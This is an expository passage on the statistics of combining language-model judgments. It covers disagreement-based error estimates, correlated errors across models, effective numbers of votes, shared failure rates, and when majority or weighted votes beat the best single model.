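In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022) trained copies of an image classifier with different random seeds and found that the rate at which two copies disagreed was close to a single copy's error rate. This is surprising because disagreements can be counted without knowing the correct answers. They proved that the two rates are equal if the population of copies is calibrated, meaning that an answer given by a fraction $h$ of the copies is right with probability $h$.

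For yes/no questions the proof is short. Consider the questions on which a fraction $h$ of the models answers yes, and draw two models at random. They disagree if one says yes and the other no, which has probability

$$h(1-h)+(1-h)h=2h(1-h).$$

By calibration, the true answer to these questions is yes with probability $h$, as if it were the answer of one more model drawn from the same population. A randomly drawn model is wrong if it answers yes and the truth is no, or the reverse, which again has probability $h(1-h)+(1-h)h = 2h(1-h)$. At every $h$, then, a model's error rate equals the rate at which two models disagree, so the two rates are also equal on average.

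The rate at which two models disagree need not equal the rate at which each is wrong. In Condorcet's panel of independent 80% models, two models disagree on $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of questions, and each is wrong on 20%. With the common shock, they disagree on 17.8%, and each is still wrong on 20%. The two rates can also be equal by coincidence. In both ten-question panels, every pair disagrees on two questions and every model is wrong on two. But 2–1 votes were always wrong in panel 1 and always right in panel 2, so a two-thirds share of the vote did not mean a two-thirds chance of being right in either panel.

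Kirsch and Gal (2022), in a reply titled *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the theorem assumes calibration, and that checking calibration on a new kind of question requires the answer key the method was supposed to replace. They also found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an estimate of the error rate would be most useful. Their objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to language models from different developers than to copies of one classifier. The derivation requires a population of models in which the share giving an answer matches how often such answers are correct, and a handful of commercial models is not a sample from such a population.

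Another way to get a probability out of a panel is to ask each model for one and take the average. If every model is calibrated, the average might be expected to be calibrated too. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, proved that it isn't, unless the models always give the same number. Let $Y$ be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two calibrated forecasts, and let $\bar f$ be their average. Calibration implies $E[Yf_i]=E[f_i^2]$ for each forecast, and if the average were calibrated, $E[Y\bar f]$ would equal $E[\bar f^2]$. The difference is instead

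$$E[Y\bar f]-E[\bar f^2]=\tfrac{1}{2}E[f_1^2]+\tfrac{1}{2}E[f_2^2]-E[\bar f^2]=\tfrac{1}{4}E\big[(f_1-f_2)^2\big],$$

which is positive whenever the forecasts sometimes differ. A positive difference means that the average is too timid: true statements are more common than it claims when it is high, and less common when it is low.

Suppose two models judge statements that are true half the time. Each gives either 80% or 20%, each is calibrated, and their errors are independent. If both give 80%, the average is 80%, but the statement is true 94% of the time, because each model's odds are 4 to 1 and the combined odds are $4 \times 4 = 16$ to 1. If one gives 80% and the other 20%, the average of 50% is correct. Moving the average further from 50% could correct it, but the right amount depends on how much the models' evidence overlaps. If both models give 80% based on the same evidence, the combined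 probability should be no more than 80%.

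## How often different models make the same mistake

In the examples above, the models shared mistakes by assumption. Several large studies have measured how often real models do, and all found far more shared errors than independent models would produce. Their figures are hard to compare because some studies count identical wrong answers, while others count any question that two models, or every model tested, get wrong.

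### Identical wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. The other, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often their wrong answers matched. They left out the rest because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

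HELM's questions have three wrong options, so when two models are both wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, and the average pair there matched 42.3% of the time. The rate was above chance for 97.5% of pairs on HELM and all pairs on Hugging Face.

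The 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong. If two models are both wrong on 10% of questions, they give the same wrong answer on about 6% of all questions.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

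More accurate models made the same mistake more often, even after a regression adjusted for shared developers. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, sharing a developer added 6.6, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

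Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that also uses the questions models get right. It subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models agree if each draws its answer from the probabilities it gives the options. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that they would agree if they were independent, and each kept its average probability on the right answer and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If two models each put an average of 80% on the right answer to four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 = 0.653$. If they agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence gives, and 1 means complete agreement.

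They applied this measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that similarities between models from the same developer could not produce the result. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was almost the same at every level of question difficulty, which counts against the explanation that all models err alike on harder questions. The trend depends somewhat on the measure. It also appeared in a simpler count of shared errors, but not in a standard distance between the models' probability distributions. The two studies drew on the same leaderboard, so they don't confirm each other as fully as studies of two separate samples would.

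### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on a language task called MNLI. The models read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Some correlation is expected because some items are harder than others, so Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The correlation between the shuffled errors was only 0.06.

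A formula from survey sampling, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes. If $n$ quantities each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent quantities has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

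$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For the nine judges on MNLI, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.18. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times 0.44) = 9/4.52 = 1.99$ independent votes. Adding judges soon stops helping, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.44, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent votes.

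On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51, which made 9.1% of their 319 unanimous answers wrong. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, so their disagreement gave some warning. The all-wrong rate was 5.1%, but the shared-error floor, which counts only the items where all nine gave the same wrong label, was 2.9%.

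Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature hardly changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Some of the shared "errors" may be a difference in usage. About half of the confusions on the items every model got wrong came from models answering "contradiction" too readily, and the models may use that word more broadly than the annotators did. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

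The formula for effective votes describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority. The five-model panel with the common shock had an error correlation of 0.44, which makes it worth 1.8 votes, yet its majority was right 89% of the time. If two independent models are each right 80% of the time and ties are broken at random, their vote is also right 80% of the time.

The formula fits numerical estimates better, because people do average those. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small open models to questions whose answers can only be estimated. They measured errors in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. By the formula, thirty answers from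 one model would be equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers from different models would be equivalent to 1.65.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

The all-wrong rate caps the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers. It has to be measured directly because pairwise correlations don't determine it. Chen measured it with a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, though some tests used only part of the pool. MATH-500 and MATH-Hard are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

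| Questions | Models | All wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The 18 models solved 45% of the programming problems on average. If their errors had been independent, all 18 would have failed on at most about two problems in 100,000.

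The rates are imprecise, as the intervals show. The programming figure is based on five problems, so one more or one fewer would move it by 1.6 points. The rows involve different numbers of models, and adding a model can lower the all-wrong rate but never raise it, so models may not all fail together more often in programming than in mathematics. Chen left out "thinking" variants, which reason at length before answering, and the best single model solved only 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems. A panel of today's strongest reasoning systems would probably have a lower all-wrong rate on those problems.

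The two GPQA rows come from an experiment on answer format. Chen took questions from the multiple-choice test, removed the options and asked for a written answer. Five other models judged whether each answer matched the reference. All 18 models gave usable answers to 79 questions, and on ten of these they were all wrong. On the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the share that every model got wrong was close to zero. The 11 models that took both versions averaged 66% accuracy on multiple choice and 51% on written answers.

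Much of the difference comes from guessing. If 18 models don't know the answer to a four-option question and guess independently, the chance that they all miss is $0.75^{18}$, or about 0.6%. For 52 models it is less than one in a million. Without options, a guess is almost never right, so when no model knows the answer, they usually all get it wrong. With more options, a shared miss is also more likely. Fifteen independent guessers would all miss a ten-option question 21% of the time, but a four-option question only 1.3% of the time. Real guesses are not independent, so these figures only show the direction of the effect. It fits another of Chen's results, in which 15 models were all wrong on 6 of 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options. Options can also help a model recognize an answer that it would not have produced unaided.

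A near-zero all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't show that a majority vote is reliable. One model out of 52 may have guessed correctly by luck, and the vote would not return that model's answer. With free response, every model fails on more questions, but the wrong answers may match less often. The all-wrong rate doesn't measure how often wrong answers match, so it can't show which format is safer for someone who relies on unanimous answers.

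The size of the format effect is uncertain. The free-response rate rose to 24.1% if all five judges had to mark an answer correct, and fell to 3.8%, or three questions, if one judge was enough. The multiple-choice panel was also larger, which by itself would lower the rate. On the other hand, Chen had to drop 51 of the 130 questions because at least one model gave no usable answer. The models did worse on those questions, so a complete test would probably have found more shared failures.

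### Whether mixing developers helps

A common precaution is to choose models from different developers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested how much this helps by having 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true. It measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. By the formula given earlier for two models, false agreement equals the product of their error rates plus a correlation term.

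The study read each model's verdict both from its text output and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within them). With another type, correlation was also lower across families (0.35, compared with 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

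The benefit is small because mixing families lowers only the correlation term in false agreement. Among families with more than one model, mixing reduced that term from 4.9% to 3.8% with the first type of probe. The product of the error rates stayed at about 5% because models from another family were not more accurate. Accuracy had a larger effect. Reading verdicts from probes instead of text reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, and nearly all of the reduction came from the product term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it is better to test a particular pair than to assume that models from different families will make different mistakes.

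Other studies also found a modest family effect. In Kohli's panel, the two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Chen found average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro.

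Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. The decomposition study gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their text outputs were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check misses the remaining errors, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

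### Why models share mistakes

Shared training text is the most obvious reason for models to make the same mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that large collections of text contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce, although later training removes some common misconceptions. That later training may also make models more alike. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon with Llama and Mistral models of similar size. Falcon's similarity scores with them were 0.04 and 0.02 before the models were trained to follow instructions, and 0.17 and 0.16 afterward. Similar instruction data could explain the increase, but this comparison covers only a few finished models. None of these studies trained models on different text while keeping everything else the same, so the contribution of shared data is unknown.

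Models can also choose the same wrong answer because it is more tempting than the others. If two models are both wrong, and each has a 75% chance of having chosen the same tempting option and a 12.5% chance of having chosen each of the other two, they match 59% of the time. Kim and colleagues found about the same rate on HELM. A tendency to fall for the same option could therefore be enough to explain the match rate, though matching errors harm a vote whatever their cause.

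*ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, is weaker evidence than it first appears that some wrong options tempt many models. On its Amharic questions, more than 50% of wrong answers fell on the most popular wrong option, and the paper compares this with 33% for an even spread. But random choices are rarely spread evenly. The test used 14 models, and their accuracy in Amharic was near chance, so about ten would be wrong on a typical question. If ten models choose at random among three wrong options, the most popular one gets 49% of their answers on average. Kim and colleagues' pairwise measure doesn't have this problem, because two random choices among three wrong options have exactly a one-in-three chance of matching.

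Some models also tend to choose certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this tendency was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after accounting for their overall skill. But it came mostly from one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain much of the correlation between strong models' errors.

Mislabelled questions are a more serious rival explanation, because when the answer key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly are marked wrong for giving the same answer. This problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose 2% of four-option questions have a wrong key and two models otherwise err independently and at random. If each model's true accuracy is 70%, their answers match on 38% of the questions where both are marked wrong. At 95% accuracy, the figure is 87%. Mislabelled questions alone could therefore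 make more accurate models appear to share more errors, which is the pattern that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report.

Faulty labels are more common in some benchmarks than in others. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked models' apparent errors by hand. In its results, faulty questions account for between 0% and 93% of those errors, depending on the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had inherited errors from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that Goel and colleagues used.

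But correlated errors also appear where labels are good. In the decomposition study, errors in text outputs had a correlation of 0.28 on a set of simple statements with almost no labelling errors, and 0.24 on TruthfulQA, the set with the noisiest labels. Chen kept only programming problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader, and all 18 models still failed five of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their answer key as suspect, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. They also found that all 15 models overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, a shared bias that can't come from a few bad labels. Faulty labels probably inflate the figures from some leaderboards, and may exaggerate the trend with accuracy, but they don't explain all of the shared error.

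### What correlation leaves open

None of these figures show whether a particular panel will outperform its best judge. On SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, the error correlation among Kohli's nine judges was 0.35. Their majority was right on 77.7% of items, while the best judge was right on 84.2%. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judge configurations with nearly the same error correlation, 0.36. That panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every one of its judges.

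Correlated errors explain why voting is less accurate than it would be if the models erred independently. On MNLI, nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy. The real panel reached 72.0%, almost the same as its best judge's 71.8%. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, as the rule for independent voters recommends, raised the result only to 72.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other judges, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

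Majority voting is more accurate than the best single model when the other models outvote it to correct its mistakes more often than they overrule its right answers. The gain in accuracy is the difference between the shares of questions where each happens. An average correlation combines the overlaps between pairs of models but doesn't show which answer won on each question, so one has to run the vote on questions with known answers and count both cases.

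## Experiments on whether the majority answer is more often true

Two studies from 2026 tested votes on questions with known answers and reached opposite conclusions. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues pooled 125 votes per question from five models, and none of their five voting rules consistently beat a single answer. Liu had models from different developers choose among solutions to 30 competition problems. The models chose a correct one 56.7% of the time, while a vote over repeated samples from one model was right 36.7% of the time. The results conflict largely because the studies compared the vote with different alternatives and asked for different kinds of answers.

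### Polling five open models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested open models ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on yes/no and true/false questions. A hundred were factual questions from BoolQ, a hundred asked whether an everyday scenario makes sense (Com2Sense), a hundred were about events after the models' training, and 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. Each model answered each question 25 times. The researchers then tried five ways of choosing a final answer: a plain majority, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by stated confidence, votes weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be, and a rule called Surprisingly Popular, explained below.

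They also ran majority votes within each model. The table gives the percentage accuracy of single answers, then of the majority of 25.

| Model | BoolQ | Future events | Humanity's Last Exam | Com2Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | 52.6 → 53.8 | 27.3 → 28.7 | not reported |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 | 10.1 → 11.7 | 62.5 → 38.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 49.3 → 45.4 | 11.7 → 8.7 | 65.0 → 41.2 |
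| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 49.8 → 50.0 | 28.2 → 25.1 | 51.7 → 28.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 51.8 → 52.1 | 21.4 → 20.2 | 75.6 → 77.1 |

On BoolQ, voting raised the accuracy of two models and left the other three unchanged. The larger gain, from 74.0% to 79.9%, could be chance, since the 95% interval for the second figure runs from 72% to 88%. With intervals that wide, a real gain of several points could also go undetected. On future events the models were no more accurate than random guessing, and taking a majority vote of random guesses doesn't improve accuracy.

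Voting among one model's answers could not help much, because the answers hardly varied. The prompt asked for a yes or no without written reasoning, and changing the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the winning answer in only 2.9% of cases. By contrast, self-consistency, as Wang and colleagues designed it, counts the conclusions of different lines of reasoning.

In the Com2Sense column, the majority of 25 answers is 23 to 24 points less accurate than a single answer for three models, which is possible only if many votes were close. GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, while its majority vote was right on 38.9% of questions. Even if the single answers were always right on those questions, they would have to be right about 39% of the time on the rest. Votes that close should come out differently on about one question in eight when repeated, but changing the temperature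 changed the winner on only 1.5% of Com2Sense questions. The researchers probably did not collect or score the single answers and the votes in the same way, so this column is poor evidence that voting reduces accuracy.

A simpler explanation for the very low scores on Humanity's Last Exam is that its creators tested candidate questions on leading models and rejected those that the models got right. The remaining yes/no questions are ones those models got wrong, and similar models will tend to give the same wrong answer. The exam's design therefore violates Condorcet's premise of competence, so the result is little evidence of how often a majority is wrong on ordinary questions.

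Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure of voting to correlated errors, and they tried to show that shared knowledge is not the only cause. They gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice is correct, so independent models would agree only by chance. Some pairs agreed more often, and the highest Cohen's kappa for any pair was 0.35. Kappa is similar to Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, but it calculates chance agreement from how often each model chooses each letter. Because kappa allows for a shared preference for one letter, these models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways. A shared habit, such as choosing a letter that occurs in the string, could explain this. The test shows that models can agree for reasons unrelated to truth, but not how much such habits matter on questions with real content.

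### A panel from several developers

In Liu's main experiment, the model Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Self-consistency returned the most common answer among the 12. For the panel's choice, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and the system returned the one of the 12 whose answer matched those of the most panel members. Both methods chose from the same 12 solutions, so the panel could not add a new answer. The last column shows how often at least one of the 12 was right.

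| Test | Problems | Majority of the 12 | Panel's choice | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

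The first five tests cover mathematics, and AIME is a competition for American school students. The 7-point gain on OlympiadBench is better evidence than the 20-point gain on AIME 2024, because it amounts to almost 50 problems rather than six.

These gains could come from diversity or from the help of stronger models. When DeepSeek wrote the 12 solutions instead, its majority answer was right on 63.3% of AIME 2024 and 53.3% of AIME 2025, or 35 of the 60 problems. A direct vote among all four models was right on 70.0% and 43.3%, or 34 of 60. So resampling DeepSeek did as well as the four-model vote, and much of the panel's lead over Qwen reflects Qwen's weakness. But having the panel choose among DeepSeek's solutions, rather than taking DeepSeek's majority answer, raised accuracy from 63.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 and from 72.1% to 76.9% on OlympiadBench, with no change on AIME 2025.

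To separate the two explanations, Liu compared panels of different models with panels made by resampling a single model, averaging the results over the four models. This equalizes the average accuracy of the members. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but the difference was only −0.8 to +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. This comparison doesn't settle whether to use a panel, since a user who knows which model is best would resample that one. Removing Claude or Kimi from the four lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70% to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. Liu concedes that the vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

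The scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are suspiciously low. The four-model vote reached only 36.9% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25% because questions normally have four options. It reached 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, although Chen measured 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Liu reports using a temperature of 0.8 for the solution pools and no randomness for single answers, but doesn't state whether the models ran in a reasoning mode or how long their answers could be. Grading errors may also have lowered the scores. The paper describes matching option letters, but the GPQA answers it quotes are free text, such as an enthalpy in kilojoules. In both Qwen's and DeepSeek's pools, the grader marked all 12 solutions wrong on about half of the MMLU-Pro questions.

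A grading fault would affect both methods, so it would not by itself explain the panel's lead, but it would make some correct answers look like errors that every model shares. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which the whole panel agreed on an answer graded as wrong, and found that two of the answers were correct but in a different format. The mathematics results are more trustworthy.

Liu used the same data to test the formula that predicts a vote's accuracy from average accuracy, error correlation and the concentration of wrong answers. Across the seven tests, the predictions were off by 2.8 points on average. The largest errors were on the two AIME sets, where the formula predicted 75.6% and 53.1% and the vote reached 70.0% and 43.3%. Each set has 30 problems, so sampling error could explain differences of that size. But all seven predictions were too high, which would be unusual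 by chance, and counting every tie as correct raises the formula's predictions.

Checking the formula this way is also easier than forecasting, because its inputs, including the models' average accuracy, came from the same questions as the votes. When Liu took the pattern of wrong answers from the other six tests instead, the predictions missed by an average of 2.4 points, but accuracy and correlation still came from the test being predicted. For a panel of stronger models on AIME 2024, the formula predicted 79.1% accuracy and the vote reached 90.0%.

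### The average member and the best member

Whether a vote looks good depends heavily on its rival. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored the same five-model panels against two rivals. The average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, a vote for the most common answer 78.1%, and the best member 84.7%. The researchers picked the best member on a separate half of the questions, as a careful user could. Someone who would otherwise choose a model at random gains 12.6 points from the vote, while someone who can test the models first loses 6.6 points by voting. (Requiring more than half the votes lowered the panel's score to 72.4%, because questions without such a majority counted as wrong.)

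For three models, a short calculation shows what the gain over the best member depends on. Let $B$ be the best member's accuracy, $D$ the average share of questions that two members both get wrong, and $F$ the all-wrong rate. Adding up the shared errors of the three pairs gives $3D$. This counts a question once if exactly two members miss it and three times if all three do. The majority is wrong once in either case, so its error rate is $3D-2F$, and its gain over the best member is

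$$G = 1 - B - 3D + 2F.$$

The last term explains why the majorities of the two ten-question panels described earlier differed so much in accuracy even though $B$ and $D$ were the same in both.

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) measured this gain for every possible panel of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. MuSiQue, the last test in the table, requires models to combine facts from several documents and write a free-form answer.

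| Test | Panels | Average gain over best member | Panels that beat it | Panels that beat it, best member chosen on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4,060 | −3.7 points | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 1,540 | −2.7 points | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| MuSiQue | 1,140 | −7.1 points | 0.6% | 3.4% |

Every panel had some questions that the best member got wrong and another member got right, so improving on the best member was always possible. But the two other members overruled a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. The fourth column understates how well the vote compares with the best member, because that member was chosen after the answers were known and its score partly reflects luck. The last column removes this advantage, and the vote still wins in only a minority of panels.

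These percentages describe a typical random panel. Many of the panels combine a strong model with two much weaker ones, which a sensible user would avoid. The scoring also counts a question as wrong when only one member is right, even if the other two give different answers. A system that followed the best member when all three disagree would do better, especially on free-form questions.

Chen found the same pattern in all 455 panels of three from a pool of 15 models. The majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on a mix of easier tests, where the models' scores were closer together. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among a larger panel of twelve models was also slightly less accurate than the best model on medical questions, at 88.0% against 88.3%.

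### Panels of equal models

If the models' errors are independent, we can calculate how close in accuracy they must be for the majority to beat the best one. Suppose the best of three models is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right with probability $x$. The majority is right with probability $0.9(2x-x^2)+0.1x^2$, which exceeds 0.9 only if $x$ is above 0.75. Shared errors usually raise that threshold.

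Chen tested the case in which voting should do best, using six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. The experiment compared votes among three different models with votes among three samples from the single best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for samples from one model. The mixed vote was more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing up the samples, by 1 to 5 points and by 2.7 points on average. However, all 60 comparisons reuse the same models and questions, so they amount to one experiment. On MATH-500, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

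Experiments on combining written answers also suggest that quality matters more than variety. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced a method in which several models answer a prompt, and another model reads their answers and writes a new one. The process can run through several layers. It differs from voting because the last model can give an answer that none of the others proposed. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Self-MoA, which instead combines repeated answers from the single best model. It scored 6.6% higher than the mixed-model version on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended writing, and 3.8% higher on average across several tests that included MMLU and MATH. They explain that mixing models often lowers the average quality of the answers combined. Chen's result fits this explanation, since the mixed panels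 won only after the experiment limited differences in quality.

### Counting the votes differently

If weak models make a panel less accurate, a rule that discounts their votes might help. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the Surprisingly Popular rule for human crowds in 2017. It is meant to find an informed minority without advance information about who belongs to it. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

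The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is more famous. Suppose 80% of people wrongly answer yes and expect 95% of the crowd to agree. The 20% who know better answer no, but they foresee the common mistake and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.92.$$

"Yes" gets 80% of the votes, less than the predicted 92%, while "no" gets 20%, more than the predicted 8%. The rule therefore selects "no", which a majority vote would have rejected.

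The rule works only if a minority knows the truth and also foresees the majority's error. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models what percentage of language models would answer yes, and found no sign that such a minority reliably exists. On the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's recommendation was right 80% of the time, compared with about half the time on the other sets. The appendix contradicts the main text by describing the same exam as a case where the rule yields large gains. The tabulated results for individual models support the main text, ranging from 8% to 29%, about the same as for a plain majority.

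The 80% is less striking than it sounds. The questions were chosen because models fail them, so any rule that opposes the models will do well. Reversing the majority vote of any one of the five models would have scored between 71% and 91%.

Ai and colleagues give a more general reason for the failure. Instead of asking for predictions, they calculate them from how often each pair of models agrees. For questions with two options, shown in random order, their version of the rule reduces to a weighted vote among $N$ models, in which model $j$ has the weight

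$$w_j = 1-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j} c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the correlation between the answers of models $i$ and $j$. A model that often agrees with the others gets a low weight. But if errors are independent, the models that agree most with the rest are the most accurate ones, so the rule discounts the wrong members.

In their example, two models are always right and two guess. The accurate models always agree with each other, so each has a weight of 2/3, while each guesser has a weight of 1. When both guessers are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, they outvote the accurate models by 2 to 4/3. The rule is therefore right on 75% of questions, compared with 87.5% for a plain majority with random tie-breaking. Changing the minus sign in the formula to a plus gives the accurate models a weight of 4/3 each, and the vote is then always right. Ai and colleagues call the version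 with the plus sign the Inverse Surprising Popularity rule. Its weakness is that it would also give more weight to near-copies, whether or not they were accurate, because they agree with each other.

The inverse rule can also provide estimates of the accuracies needed for the log-odds weights, without an answer key. Ai and colleagues treated the rule's answers as correct, estimated each model's accuracy against them, and then ran a weighted vote. They tested this on MMLU, on a dataset where models predict which of two responses people prefer, and on records from a maternal health program, where models predict which women will drop out.

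| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Preferred response | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Dropping out of the program | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The table covers the strongest four-model panel. Across 16 panels and the three tasks, the weighted vote beat the plain one in more than 95% of cases, with the largest gains in panels of weak models. The weighted vote leads the best member by at most half a point, but it needs no labelled questions, whereas identifying the best member does. Adding four weaker models lowered accuracy on MMLU even with weights, to 88.6% for the weighted vote and 87.2% for the plain one.

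Weights help less when the members are similar, as with Kohli's nine judges. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy changed Liu's results by at most 1.1 points on any test. Chen trained programs to predict from the question alone which model to trust. The best one raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%, which could be chance. A language model given the same job and a description of each model's strengths sent every question to the model that was best overall.

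### Voting without debate

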